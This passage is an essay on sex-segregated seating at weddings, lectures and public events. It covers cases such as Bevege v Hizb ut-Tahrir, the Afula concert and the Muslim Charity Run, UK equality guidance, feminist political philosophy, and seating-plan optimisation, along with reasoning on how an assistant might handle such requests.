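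Cressida Wetton, in spiked's *The sex-segregation shame of a British university* (2026), accepts that the women were free to choose where they sat, but holds that a British university shouldn't facilitate separation at all, because public segregation degrades women. She also asks who brought the screens, and how anyone behind one is supposed to raise a hand to ask a question. The second question raises a strong objection, since a woman may gladly sit apart without agreeing to give up her chance to question the speaker. Wetton's general claim is harder to accept because, taken literally, it would also condemn separate hours for men and women at a public swimming pool, which many women want.

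### Bevege v Hizb ut-Tahrir

Nobody at the UWE talk is known to have asked to move, but someone had asked to in an Australian case that a New South Wales tribunal decided in March 2016.

On 10 October 2014, freelance journalist Alison Bevege went to a public lecture in Sydney about the American-led intervention in Iraq and Syria. Hizb ut-Tahrir Australia, an Islamic group that calls itself a political party, organised the lecture. Bevege was scared to go alone, so she arranged to attend with a male friend, who sat in the men's section near the front. When she tried to join him, a female usher insisted that she sit at the back with the women and children. She struggled to read the captions on the screen from there and sometimes had to crane her neck, according to *Islamic group ordered to stop segregating men and women*, a news report reposted by Middle East Forum.

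The organisers did not attend the hearing, but their spokesman, Ismail al-Wahwah, sent a letter. He wrote that the seating was not compulsory, that Bevege had not protested, and that she could have chosen another seat if she had asked. He also gave practical reasons for the layout, such as children's noise and the need to keep families near the fire exits. The tribunal believed Bevege, whose friend supported her account. It found that the men had better seats, closer to the stage and the screen, and that this was unlawful sex discrimination in a service offered to the public.

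Al-Wahwah's letter also damaged his best defence. The state's law exempts practices of a body that exists to propagate religion, if they conform to its doctrines or are necessary to avoid offending its followers. According to Religion Clause's *Australian Court Says Sex-Segregated Seating At Muslim Lecture Violates Anti-Discrimination Law* (2016), this defence failed because nobody had shown that Hizb ut-Tahrir was such a body, and because seating Bevege apart wasn't necessary if she could have sat anywhere on request. An organiser who argues that separation is optional will find it hard to argue that his religion requires it.

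Bevege had asked for $100,000 and received nothing, because she had suffered no financial loss. But the tribunal ordered al-Wahwah to make sure that notices at future public events and all promotional material stated that separate seating was not compulsory, and that ushers knew not to force anyone to sit separately. If his letter was accurate, Bevege could have sat at the front all along, but she couldn't use that option because the usher hadn't told her about it. The legal process was also slow. Civil Liberties Australia's *Bevege achieves win for choice* records that she first complained to the state's Anti-Discrimination Board, which passed the case to the tribunal, and the ruling came 17 months after the lecture.

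Neil Foster, a legal academic, criticises the decision in Law and Religion Australia's *Islam, women's seating and discrimination* (2016). He notes that the organisers stayed away, so the tribunal heard no expert evidence about Islamic belief and never properly tested the religious defence. This is a good reason not to read too much into the case. Foster also asks whether a visitor should override a religious group's long-held beliefs for the minor benefit of a different seat when the members are happy. But neither he nor the usher could tell from the silence of the women in the back rows that they were happy. And as Foster observes, the order required little more than what the organisers said they already did.

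The tribunal did not hold the building's owner liable because there was too little evidence that the owner knew about the seating. An assistant that drew the seating plan could hardly be unaware of it.

### Choices made under pressure

Even if an organiser checks for consent properly and every woman chooses the women's section, some philosophers would hesitate to treat those choices as consent, because people learn to want what they can get.

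Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is about people who seem to want things that are bad for them, such as women who go hungry so that the men of the family can eat. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would probably change in better ones. She thinks such women have often made the best of poor options, so she doesn't assume they are brainwashed, and she thinks anyone who wants to help should start by deliberating with them. A preference for sitting on the women's side at a wedding would seldom meet this definition, because sitting there hardly threatens anyone's basic flourishing. A woman who had come to believe she didn't need an education would be a much more plausible case.

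The best objection to Khader is that somebody has to decide what flourishing includes, and a devout woman may value modesty more than things a secular observer thinks essential. Khader tries to avoid this problem by including only basic goods that people in very different cultures recognise. This makes her account easier to defend but less useful for deciding how to seat people.

Clare Chambers is more suspicious of choice. In *Sex, Culture, and Justice* (2008), she argues that an unjust disadvantage is still unjust when somebody chooses it. She worries most when there is identifiable social pressure to make a choice that leaves people worse off than those who choose differently. One of her examples is women who accept the risks of breast implant surgery to meet a norm of appearance. At a lecture, her approach would mean asking whether the women's side has a worse view or fewer chances to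 speak, and whether anyone pressures women to sit there.

Social norms shape everybody's choices, including the choice to sit in mixed company. Chambers can accept this, because she objects only when the pressure comes with a disadvantage. But people disagree about what counts as a disadvantage. For a woman who covers her hair, an evening in mixed company may be the greater disadvantage. Chambers is also writing mainly about what a liberal state may do, and it doesn't follow that wedding software should second-guess a bride.

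The anthropologist Saba Mahmood spent about two years in the 1990s among women in Cairo who met in mosques to study and teach Islam. In *Politics of Piety* (2005), she describes how they practised modesty and shyness until these became part of their character, and she compares them to a pianist who submits to years of drill to play well. Mahmood thinks many feminist scholars recognise women's agency only when women resist a norm, and so overlook the agency it takes to live up to one. On her account, a woman who chooses to sit behind a screen may be trying to become more modest, rather than just putting up with the screen.

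One objection to Mahmood is that her evidence comes from women who sought this discipline out. It helps explain why a woman might want a screen, but it doesn't justify putting other women behind one. Agency also doesn't show that an arrangement is fair, since a woman can devote herself to a practice that gives her less than it gives her brother. Mahmood might agree, since she was trying to understand these women, not recommend their way of life.

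An assistant can't work out from a few messages whether someone's modesty comes from adaptation, pressure or devotion, and it shouldn't try. It can help the organiser offer equal seats and a mixed option. Women who have merely adapted to separation then have a chance to find out what else they might like, and those who want separation can still have it. As Chambers would point out, pressure can leave the mixed seats empty, so an organiser shouldn't treat empty mixed seats as proof that everyone is content.

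### Why "everyone agrees" is a weak claim

Suppose 40 women are coming to a talk, and each independently has a 10% chance of preferring mixed seating. On average, four of them would prefer it, and the chance that all 40 want separation is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If each woman's chance of preferring mixed seating were 5%, all 40 would want separation only 13% of the time. That chance would have to be below about 2% per woman for unanimity to be more likely than not.

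The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the women's opinions are independent. Friends tend to think alike, and women who dislike separation may not come. If the whole group always shared one opinion, the same 10% figure would make the women unanimous for separation 90% of the time. Real groups probably fall between these extremes, with a wedding party of close relatives nearer the 90% end than a public lecture. An organiser who claims unanimity may therefore be right, but he needs better evidence than an impression.

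Asking a group aloud whether anyone objects reveals little about whether everyone agrees. Suppose a woman who prefers mixed seats has a one-in-five chance of saying so in front of the others. About 45% of such groups would then raise no objection, although only 1.5% are unanimous, so hearing no objection would raise the probability of unanimity to only about 3%. If a private form increased the chance of an honest answer to four in five, a complete set of forms with no request for mixed seats would raise that probability to about 42%. The one-in-five and four-in-five figures are invented, but a private question will be more informative whenever people find it easier to be honest on a form than in front of a group.

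A mixed section makes most of this checking unnecessary, because even if only four women want one, they have somewhere to sit. If nobody uses it, a few chairs stay empty.

### What an organiser can do

The invitation or poster is the place to start, and one sentence is enough: "Men and women will sit separately, with a mixed section for anyone who prefers it." If there won't be a mixed section, the invitation should state that so people can decide whether to come.

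The registration form can then ask, "Where would you like to sit?" and offer the women's section, the men's section, the mixed section or no preference, with none preselected. Each adult should get a separate form, because a single household form lets a husband or father answer for everyone. Asking only for a person's sex is not enough. Middle East Forum's *United Muslims of Australia’s Quest for Success event tests gender ruling* reports that a week after the Bevege ruling, a Sydney conference was selling male and female tickets at $70 each. The prices were equal, but a female ticket records only that the buyer is a woman, not where she wants to sit.

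An assistant that runs the registration can protect people's privacy by giving the host totals instead of names. The host needs to know how many mixed seats to put out, but a father on the committee doesn't need to know that his daughter asked for one. If 40 women attend and each has a 10% chance of asking for a mixed seat, eight such seats for women would be enough about 98% of the time. It is better to provide extra, because sitting at a single table labelled "mixed" becomes a public statement. If the section is large and some couples and older relatives use it, nobody will pay much attention to who else does.

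On the day, stewards can explain where the sections are, but they shouldn't send anyone to one. A guest who changes her mind should be able to move without asking. Bevege's usher may have thought she was only being helpful, so the organiser should brief the stewards and put up a sign.

### When the assistant should ask

Asking a bride whether her female guests consent would usually be intrusive. She is one of the women concerned, the party is private, and an ordinary wedding planner wouldn't ask a couple to show that their friends approve of the seating. The question would also achieve little, since almost any host would say yes. The assistant can instead draft the invitation with a line about separate seating and mention that a mixed table is easy to add. The bride can delete the line or ignore the suggestion without defending herself. The assistant also doesn't need to ask about consent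 when a congregation is arranging its usual prayers.

Asking makes more sense when the answer would change the work. If a student society wants a registration form for a public lecture, the assistant should ask whether there will be a mixed section, because the form would have to list it. It should also ask when the user mentions that some women have objected, or wants instructions for stewards who will direct people to their seats. Before it sends invitations that name separate entrances, it can ask whether the guests already know about the arrangement.

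The assistant should ask specific questions, such as "Does the poster mention the seating?", because the organiser can check the answer. If it asks "Is everyone comfortable with this?", the organiser may answer for people he hasn't asked. It should ask the same questions of a secular organiser, such as a golf club that wants members' wives at separate tables for its annual dinner.

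## How the host's power changes the answer

If a golf club puts members' wives at separate tables, a wife who dislikes the idea can eat at home. A student whose university separates men and women at a compulsory seminar would lose marks by staying away. The university also runs the seminar for all its students, whereas the club's dinner committee answers only to its members. An assistant may have good reason to treat the same request differently depending on what people lose by staying away and whether the host claims to act for everyone.

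### From a family to a state body

A couple or family hosting a wedding acts only for itself. They choose the guests, and people don't see their seating plan as public policy. The groom's colleague can stay away and miss only a dinner, but the bride's sister might lose her family's goodwill for years if she does the same.

A congregation acts for its members, many of whom joined partly because of how it worships. A woman who leaves a synagogue over its seating gives up weekly prayers there and perhaps most of her friends, though in a large city she can often find another synagogue. A congregation that prays outdoors is still not a public authority. The Yeshiva World's *Tel Aviv Rejects Compromise For Gender-Separated Yom Kippur Tefillos*, which openly sides with the worshippers, reports that Israel's Supreme Court ordered Tel Aviv to permit prayers with a partition in Meir Park. Justice Ofer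 Grosskopf asked why the city needed to prevent them when people who didn't want Orthodox prayer didn't have to go.

A student society is harder to classify. It acts for its members, but it usually meets in university rooms and may get money from a union that represents every student. Someone who skips its private dinner misses an evening with friends, but if she skips an advertised talk, such as the one at the University of the West of England, she also misses a speaker the society invited the whole campus to hear.

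A charity that holds an event in a public park invites strangers to take part. They lose little by missing one fun run, but the charity has told them the event is for the community, so they have reason to complain if it admits only one sex.

Universities and employers can put people who stay away at a disadvantage. An employee who skips the company conference because she would have to sit in the women's block may never meet the manager who decides on her promotion. The conference is part of her job, so her employer can't defend the seating by calling the event a private party.

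A state body acts for everyone, and residents pay for its events whether they attend or not. DW's *Segregation in Israel* (2026) reports that the city of Bnei Brak began widening pavements and putting up barriers and signs to keep male and female pedestrians apart. The idea came from local rabbis, who wanted wedding guests to reach the banquet halls already separated. The city took the signs down after fierce criticism, and reportedly now plans to rearrange the streets only for large events. A couple can get much the same result by giving the hall two entrances, which doesn't restrict passers-by.

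### One singer, two events

Motty Steinmetz is a Hasidic singer who performs only when men and women sit separately. In August 2019 the Israeli city of Afula booked him for a concert in a public park, intended for a strictly Orthodox (Haredi) audience. The Israel Women's Network, an advocacy group, went to the district court in Nazareth. Ami Magazine's *Concert Canceled* (2019) reports that the judge ruled that people could stand wherever they liked and that neither organisers nor guards could enforce separation. Steinmetz then pulled out of the concert.

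Three days later, on the day of the concert, the court proposed a compromise with a men's section, a women's section and a mixed one. According to The Times of Israel's *Attorney general gives cautious backing to some gender-segregated events*, the judge wanted the sections side by side because putting women at the back would not be equal. Moshe Gafni, a Haredi politician, rejected the offer, saying "the judge will not tell us how to live". Another judge then let the city go ahead with its own version, in which the mixed section was hardly a real option. Religion News Service's *Israeli court fails to stop city concert* describes that section as a few chairs on a fenced-in patch of grass. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, in *Separate but equal*, places it outside the venue, with the performance shown on monitors.

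Israel's High Court overturned the approval too late to make any difference. Religion News Service reported that the judges had declared segregation at publicly funded events illegal, but this appears to be wrong. Abraham quotes them as expressing "no opinion" on the substantive dispute, and Al-Monitor (2019) also describes their grounds as purely procedural, namely that the Nazareth court should not have reopened its own decision. The Afula case therefore doesn't prove that Israeli law forbids such concerts or that it permits them.

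Defenders of the concert had a reasonable complaint, since the city was putting on 360 summer events and had planned one for Haredi residents according to their customs. Leah Aharoni, an Orthodox activist, argued that the women's lobby had patronised Orthodox women while trying to take away entertainment that suited them. In *'I don't exclude women,' says haredi singer* (Bleich, 2019), Steinmetz says that women have a designated place at his concerts. But Al-Monitor reports that in Afula the men sat in the centre and danced, while the women sat quietly off to the side.

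The city's role as host is a better objection to the concert than lack of choice, since a resident who disliked the seating had hundreds of other events to choose from. If a guard working for the city tells a woman where she may sit, her local government is enforcing a religious rule on her. The attorney general, Avichai Mandelblit, called separation in the public sphere harmful to equality but thought a local authority might hold such an event in "special circumstances". Religion Clause's *Israel's Courts Wrestle With Sex-Segregated Cultural Events* (2019) reports that later that month a court in Haifa cancelled another city concert, at which Steinmetz was due to sing to men only. That concert would have excluded all women, including devout women who wanted separate seating.

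In August 2026 Steinmetz sang at the wedding of the Israeli pop star Omer Adam and Sacha Israelovich in Portofino, Italy. Israel National News' *Why Omer Adam's wedding will have separate seating for men and women* (2026) cited a magazine report that Steinmetz had made separate seating at the ceremony a condition of appearing. People close to him said that the condition is in his contract and that anyone who books him knows about it. Israel National News later reported that men and women sat apart for the ceremony. The Jewish Chronicle (2026) reported about 100 guests.

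The singer and his terms were the same, but Adam and Israelovich were free to accept those terms on their own behalf or hire someone else. When Afula accepted them, it committed itself to separating members of the public by sex at a taxpayer-funded event. Who the host was doesn't determine whether guests knew about the seating or whether both sides could see. Walking out of the wedding would also have been harder than leaving a park in Afula, because the guests had flown in by private jet and the couple had asked them to hand over their phones at the entrance.

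An assistant could have drawn up a seating plan with two blocks for the Portofino ceremony without asking why. If Afula's events office had made the same request and attached the singer's contract, the assistant should have proposed three sections of equal quality inside the venue and pointed out that the contract doesn't bind the audience.

### British rules for campuses and public events

A dispute over university speakers did much to shape British guidance on such events. In late 2013 Universities UK, which represents the country's universities, published advice that included a hypothetical case study of a speaker who wanted men and women to sit apart. It suggested that agreeing might be "appropriate" if neither sex was worse off. Times Higher Education's *Gender segregation on campus "unlawful"* reports that politicians accused Universities UK of pandering to extremists, and that it dropped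 the case study after the prime minister, David Cameron, joined the criticism. The National Secular Society's *Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2014) emphasises the part played in that December's withdrawal by the regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which had called the passage potentially unlawful.

The EHRC published its own guidance in July 2014, which Local Government Lawyer's *Equality watchdog issues guidance on gender segregation at university events* quotes at length. Equality law doesn't cover acts of worship, so a congregation may separate men and women while it prays. Once an event goes beyond worship, the courts are "likely to consider any gender segregation to be unlawful". This includes lectures and meetings for students, staff or the public, on or off campus.

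The EHRC did not declare it illegal for people to choose to sit apart, but it warned that a university would face a significant "evidential challenge" in showing that the choice was real, which might make the arrangement impractical. It advised that the "safest approach" is not to encourage separate seating at all except in worship. So a society that puts up signs for "brothers" and "sisters", and tells anyone who asks that the signs are optional, is probably not breaking the law. But it is taking the risk the EHRC warned about, because a court could ask how other attendees were supposed to know they had a choice.

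The distinction between worship and other activities can apply within a single event. If a society holds sunset prayers and then a lecture in the same hall, an assistant can draw up two seating plans, with separate rows for the prayers and free seating for the lecture. A ten-minute tea break in between would let people change seats without drawing attention to it.

The EHRC's new code of practice for services, public functions and associations has more legal weight than the campus guidance. The government laid it before Parliament on 21 May 2026. Neither House disapproved it within the 40 days allowed, according to the Scottish Government's *Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026). Hill Dickinson's *EHRC's updated statutory code of practice now in force* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 5 August. It replaced a code from 2011. Courts in England, Scotland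 and Wales must now consider any part of it that is relevant to a case, although it creates no legal duties of its own.

According to the EHRC's *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations, 2026* (2026), the rules for services apply whether or not anyone pays, and small providers are not exempt. The rules for associations cover only bodies with at least 25 members that select who may join. A society with 15 members can therefore fall outside the rules for associations but still have to follow the rules for services when it opens a talk to the public. University teaching comes under a different part of the Equality Act, so the 2014 guidance remains more specific about campus events.

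### Who counts as a woman

The biggest change in the new code concerns who belongs on the women's side. The campaign group For Women Scotland took the Scottish government to court, and in April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act mean biological sex. Under the Act, a trans woman therefore counts as a man at a women's session, even if she has a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal sex for many other purposes.

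The ruling matters most to an organiser who needs a legal exception to keep men out. Howes Percival (2026) point out that if a women's swimming session admits trans women, the code no longer treats it as a single-sex service. A man the organiser turned away could then argue that the exception didn't apply. But the Act still protects trans people from discrimination for being trans, so the organiser can't bar a trans guest from a conference just because its dinner has two sections. Times Higher Education's *EHRC guidance on single-sex spaces a 'big shift' for universities* reports that universities should offer a third or gender-neutral space. A mixed section can serve that purpose at a dinner, as long as the trans guest isn't the only person in it.

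Biological sex can also be a poor guide to what the women in the room want. A trans man with a beard is a woman under the Act, but many women who cover their hair would not uncover it in front of him. The Supreme Court foresaw a similar problem and accepted that a women's service may sometimes exclude trans men who look masculine.

None of this determines where a trans friend should sit at a private wedding. The bride and groom can decide that, ideally after asking the friend in private. An assistant has no reason to ask a wedding guest for a certificate. For public events, it should check current guidance. According to a judgment on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) website, the EHRC published an interim update on the ruling in April 2025, revised it, and removed it from its own site that October. A model trained on 2025 web pages could easily repeat the update as current.

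### The Muslim Charity Run

The East London Mosque's run on 12 October 2025, open to men, boys of all ages and girls under 12, prompted an argument about which legal exception could cover it. International Business Times UK's *Why Are Women Over 12 Excluded* (2025) reports that the mosque defended the rule as standard for single-sex sport and relied on section 195 and Schedule 23 of the Equality Act. Section 195 allows separate competitions where average differences in strength or stamina would put one sex at a disadvantage, which fits awkwardly with a fun run advertised as "inclusive". Schedule 23 fits even less well, because its exception for religious organisations covers restrictions based on religion, belief and sexual orientation, but not sex.

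Section 193 looks more promising. It lets organisers limit an activity that supports a charity to one sex, which is why women-only fundraising runs are lawful. The mosque's difficulty was that it let young girls run. Russell-Cooke's *Mosque's ban on female fun-runners breached law, says barrister* (2025) quotes Lui Asquith, a solicitor, who argued that if men, boys and girls ran in a single race, the race was mixed, because the law sets no minimum age for protection from sex discrimination. The mosque would therefore have had a better defence if it had excluded girls of every age. Asquith also thought that a men-only race for adults might be justifiable if too few women wanted their own race, and the mosque gave low take-up as its reason.

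Baroness Gohir of Muslim Women's Network UK at first said the run broke the law. Two days after the race, her organisation explained in its *Clarification of position on Muslim charity run* (2025) that it had come to a milder view only after reviewing the Equality Act. Gohir added that men and women are often much closer together on the pilgrimage to Mecca than they would be on a run. She also suspected that much of the outrage had more to do with hostility to Muslims than concern for women.

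The EHRC assessed the run and decided in November not to take further action "at this stage", noting that the organisers had promised to review their policies and the event's format, as Civil Society's *Charity 'committed to reviewing' policies after excluding women from fundraising run* (2025) reports. BBC's *Muslim Charity Run reviews policies after backlash* adds that the EHRC would look again if it received further complaints. This was a decision about enforcement, so neither the mosque nor its critics can claim that the regulator ruled in their favour.

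For 2026 the organisers planned two races. Human Appeal's *The Muslim Charity Run*, a page from one of the charities that runners could support, advertised a men's run in Victoria Park on 13 September and a women's run at Mile End Stadium on 26 September. Each cost £10 and was open to all ages of one sex, which suits section 193 much better. The change also gave women and older girls a race, but young girls could no longer run with their fathers. The men had a route through a park, while the women had a running track, on which five kilometres would normally mean twelve and a half laps. Some women may prefer a stadium because it is less exposed to passers-by.

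### Whether leaving is a real option

The mosque could repair most of the harm by adding a second race, because the women had lost only a morning's run. Some women would lose much more by leaving their community, and political philosophers disagree about how much a right to leave protects them.

Susan Moller Okin thought the right to leave a group protects women poorly. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) argues that most cultures are largely concerned with home, marriage and children, and that many aim to give men control over women in those areas. When a state grants a minority special rights to keep its customs, it tends to listen to the group's leaders, who are mostly older men, so the rights can strengthen their hold on women inside the group. *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) argues that girls in such groups often get less education, marry earlier and learn to put others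 first, so the women with most reason to leave may be the least able to. Many also love the community they would have to give up, and Okin thought they shouldn't have to choose between it and fair treatment.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies on the right to leave. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a good society as a collection of associations that may run their own affairs, even illiberally, as long as nobody forces members to stay. Members may have to give up a great deal to leave, but he thinks this doesn't make them unfree. He also questions who would intervene to help them, since a state powerful enough to reform every minority's family life is powerful enough to abuse those minorities, and history gives them good reason to worry that it would.

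Kukathas has a strong case against banning separate weddings, but he makes leaving sound simpler than it is. A 19-year-old woman with no money of her own may have a right to leave but nowhere to sleep. Okin can make religious women sound more helpless than they are, and much of her evidence comes from practices far more serious than separate seating, such as forced marriage and polygamy. Abraham, who defends the Afula concert, supports Okin's case when he concedes that a Haredi woman who dislikes separation may be unable to say so because of the social consequences. He still denies that anyone may force an adult to live against her stated wishes.

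Hostility from outside the Muslim community can also keep women quiet. Arnesa Abuljusmic-Kustura, a genocide researcher quoted in The New Arab, wrote that racists immediately seize on any criticism she makes of Muslims, and that this is why many women never complain.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to take that person's interests into account. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Suppose a father pays for his daughter's wedding and has never refused her anything. If he could throw her out of the house for requesting a mixed table, and she has nowhere else to go, then on Pettit's account he dominates her even if he never does it.

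Nearly every family involves some domination, so an assistant that refused to help wherever it found any would help with very few weddings. But domination comes in degrees, and a daughter with a salary and her own flat is subject to much less of it. Pettit's account is most useful for prompting the question of what would happen if she said no.

### The objection from family power

That question makes it harder to argue that private hosts deserve more freedom. A university that mistreats a student has to worry about an appeals process, a students' union and newspapers. A father may face none of these, and he can threaten to throw his daughter out of her home and cut her off from her younger sisters. Critics can fairly object that the law protects strangers at a two-hour lecture but doesn't protect a bride from pressure by her relatives.

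The objection is right about power. Equality law concentrates on hosts who serve the public, and it was not designed to assess whether a woman is afraid of her father. But other laws do apply within families. Forced marriage has been a specific crime in England and Wales since 2014, with a maximum sentence of seven years, and courts can make orders to protect someone at risk of it. Since 2023 it has also been an offence there to arrange a marriage for anyone under 18, even if the child agrees and the ceremony has no legal force. These laws concern how relatives treat the bride and don't regulate seating at the wedding.

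An assistant has good reason to do the same. A controlling father could force his daughter into a marriage whether or not the wedding is segregated. Questioning every family that wants separate seating would insult thousands of willing brides, and fathers who were coercing their daughters would lie. It would also direct suspicion at Muslims and Orthodox Jews, while a secular family forcing a marriage would get its seating plan without any questions. The family's power is a reason to take signs of coercion seriously when they appear, however the guests are seated.

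### Signs of coercion at a private wedding

Parental involvement, an arranged marriage and strict religious observance are weak evidence of coercion, even if they look suspicious to an outsider, and they should not change an assistant's answer. Parents often pay for weddings, type the messages and overrule the couple about tables. In an arranged marriage, relatives introduce the couple, who are free to refuse.

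Other details should change the answer. The user may mention that the bride hasn't agreed to marry, doesn't know that the trip abroad is for her wedding, or is under 18. Someone may have taken her passport or phone, or threatened her with violence, homelessness or trouble over her immigration status. The task itself can also be a way of controlling her, for example if a relative wants the assistant to answer the bride's messages in her name or keep a particular friend from speaking to her. A cousin at the door of the women's room is normally there to keep men out, but if the user wants him to stop the bride from leaving, the family is holding her against her will.

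Many cases are less clear. A bride might write, "Dad will go mad if there's a mixed table." The assistant can ask what she thinks would happen. If she expects an argument and a week of sulking, this is an ordinary family dispute, and the assistant can help her find a layout her father might accept or draft what to say to him. If she expects him to hit her or throw her out, the assistant should put her safety ahead of the seating plan.

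If the bride is the user and seems to be in danger, the assistant should stop planning and ask whether she can talk safely. In Britain, it can refer her to the government's Forced Marriage Unit, or to the police in an emergency. It shouldn't suggest that she talk things through with her family, because British guidance for professionals warns that mediation can put victims at greater risk. A relative may share her account or see her screen, so the assistant shouldn't leave notes about the conversation in a planning document or email anyone on her behalf unless she asks.

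If the user is a relative who has said that the bride refuses to marry, the assistant should decline to plan the ceremony. A table plan would contribute very little to a forced marriage, but the wrong is grave enough that even a small contribution matters. The assistant can be much less strict when the pressure concerns only the seating. If a mother wants separate tables and her daughter would prefer mixed ones, the assistant can still draw up a plan, preferably with a mixed table in it. The plan should leave out anything the daughter has told the assistant in confidence.

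## Drawing up seating plans and separate entrances

A family that wants separate tables, and in which nobody is under threat, mostly needs a plan that fits the room. An assistant can produce one in six steps:

1. Collect the guests' preferences, privately where possible, along with any feuds, wheelchairs and small children.
2. Choose a layout, such as an aisle, a curtain or two rooms, and a place for the mixed tables.
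3. Assign guests to tables within each section.
4. Decide which door each section will arrive through.
5. Check that everyone can get out in a fire.
6. Compare what each side gets.

In practice the steps overlap. Exits rule out more layouts than anything else, so the assistant should ask where the doors are before suggesting where to hang a curtain. Otherwise, a couple might not hear about a missing fire exit until step 5, when they may already have printed the place cards.

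### Seating as an optimisation problem

Planners can treat seating as an optimisation problem in which they divide guests among tables of fixed size to minimise the total penalty for bad pairings. Checking every plan is impractical. Lewis and Carroll (2016), in *Creating Seating Plans*, calculate that 48 guests can fill six tables of eight in about 2.9 × 10^33 ways. The problem is also NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer.

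Lewis and Carroll designed their seating method for a free wedding website. The host first groups people who must sit together, such as couples and parents with young children, then marks pairs of groups as "definitely apart" (a weight of infinity), "rather apart" (1) or "rather together" (−1). Each plan gets a score, and lower is better. When two groups share a table, the score changes by the pair's weight multiplied by the total number of people in the two groups. In one example, Pat's group of two would rather not sit with Ruth's group of three, so seating them together adds 5. John's group of four and Ken's group of three get on well, so seating them together subtracts 7. Each table also adds 1 for every person above or below an even share.

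The program first separates the "definitely apart" pairs, starting with the groups that have the fewest tables available to them. If it can't keep every such pair apart, it adds a table and tries again. It then swaps groups between tables to lower the plan's penalty score, without reuniting any of those pairs. It can't undo a swap for the next few moves, which stops it from cycling through the same plans.

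In tests with 50 groups, or roughly 225 guests, Lewis and Carroll's method finished every run within five seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. They also gave a commercial solver ten minutes on each problem. In the 119 cases where both methods found a valid plan, Lewis and Carroll's was better in 94 and worse in six. The solver never proved that any plan was the best possible, so an assistant should offer a good plan without promising the best one.

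If the venue's tables hold only ten people, a penalty of 1 per person is too lenient a limit on table size. *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023) sets a firm capacity for each table and maximises how much people at the same table want to sit together. Whether the limit is a penalty or a firm capacity, an assistant that can run code should use a program, because a language model that writes out a long table list directly can easily seat somebody twice.

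Segregation makes the calculation easier. If men and women never share a table, the planner can ignore pairings between them and solve each side separately. Suppose the 48 guests are 24 men and 24 women, with three tables each. Each side then has about 9.5 billion possible plans, compared with 2.9 × 10^33 for all 48 guests together. Any mixed tables form a third problem of the same kind. The planner can also solve everything in one calculation by barring each man from the women's tables and each woman from the men's, using an extension that Lewis and Carroll describe for guests who can't sit at particular tables.

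Splitting the problem has two drawbacks. A small section has fewer tables for keeping enemies apart, so a mixed section with four tables can't seat five families who all refuse to share. Households also can no longer be treated as groups, since a father and son may be on one side and a mother and daughter on the other. The program will report a low penalty score because it no longer counts the wish of husbands and wives to sit together.

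Judging a plan by its stability reveals that omission. *Designing Pairwise-Stable Agent Seating Arrangements* (Glitzner, 2026) calls an arrangement stable if no two guests would both rather be with each other than with their favourite neighbour, and proves that a stable arrangement always exists if tables have at least three seats. A planner could therefore find one for the men and another for the women, but the proof doesn't cover pairs on opposite sides of the curtain. A husband and wife who would each prefer the other's company to anyone's at their own table would make the overall arrangement unstable, and they may well leave their tables to talk in the lobby. Some couples will happily accept being apart for one evening. For the others, the planner needs mixed tables, and guests should choose their own section before the program is used to assign tables.

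### A wedding with 240 guests

Suppose a couple invite 240 people to a hall with tables of ten. Of these guests, 96 choose the men's side, 108 the women's side and 36 the mixed family tables. Without sections, the guests would fill exactly 24 tables. With three sections, the men need ten tables, the women eleven and the mixed section four, which makes 25 tables and leaves ten seats empty.

It would be unkind to fill nine men's tables and leave six people at the last one, so the assistant can put ten men at each of six tables and nine at each of the other four. The women fit at nine tables of ten and two of nine, and each mixed table has nine guests. That leaves four spare seats for men, two for women and four at the mixed tables, so a few guests can change their minds on the day.

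Mixed tables take up no extra space in this example, though a host may worry that they will. If the 36 guests divided evenly between the two sides instead, the 114 men would need twelve tables and the 126 women thirteen, which is still 25 in total. A different split can require another table. For example, sections of 91, 101 and 48 guests need 26. But three sections never need more than two tables beyond the minimum for the whole party, which is a small addition at a wedding of this size.

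The mixed tables also need a place. If they go on the men's side, the bride and her friends can still uncover on the women's side. There would then be 132 people on the men's side and 108 on the women's, so a curtain down the exact middle would give the women more floor per person. The assistant should place the curtain according to the number of people on each side and then check where the doors are.

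### Guests who do not fit two groups

Some guests are hard to seat on either side. For example, the bride's aunt might use a wheelchair and rely on her adult son to help her eat. At a mixed table, she could have help from her son, who knows what she needs, but she would miss the dancing with her sisters. She could sit with her sisters instead and have a niece or a hired female carer help, if she is comfortable with that person. Her son could also join her at the edge of the women's section for the meal, but any woman who covers would have to stay covered until he left.

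In a first draft, the assistant should reserve two adjacent seats for the bride's aunt and her companion at a mixed table near a step-free door, because going without help is worse for the aunt than sitting away from her sisters. The bride can then ask her aunt what she prefers. American building rules already normally keep wheelchair users and their companions together. For halls with fixed seats, the International Code Council's *2025 Oregon Fire Code* (2025) counts a companion's seat along with each wheelchair space.

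A ten-year-old boy could sit with his mother, with his father, at a mixed table or with other children. Sitting with his mother makes sense if his father isn't there, and many families treat a boy of his age as a child. But some women who would uncover in front of a five-year-old won't do so in front of a ten-year-old, and he may be mortified to spend the evening among his mother's friends. The men's side suits him if his father, an uncle or an older brother will look after him. A mixed table lets him sit with both parents. Customs differ, so the assistant shouldn't invent an age limit. It can ask the couple for one, put it on the invitation so that parents know beforehand, and let the boy's parents choose if he is close to it.

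The bride may also have a friend who is a trans woman. On the women's side, she can sit with the bride's other friends, as she would at any other party. A guest who uncovers only among women might object if she found out later, but the bride can't warn that guest without revealing something private about her friend. Hosts who go by sex at birth may prefer to seat her on the men's side, but that could reveal to strangers that she is trans, and she might reasonably decide to stay at home. At a mixed table, nobody has to classify her. This works well if she knows people there, but not if she would be alone among the groom's cousins.

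The assistant can present these options and let the couple choose. It shouldn't guess anyone's history from a name, or note the reason for someone's seat in a guest list the caterer will read.

### Entrances and exits

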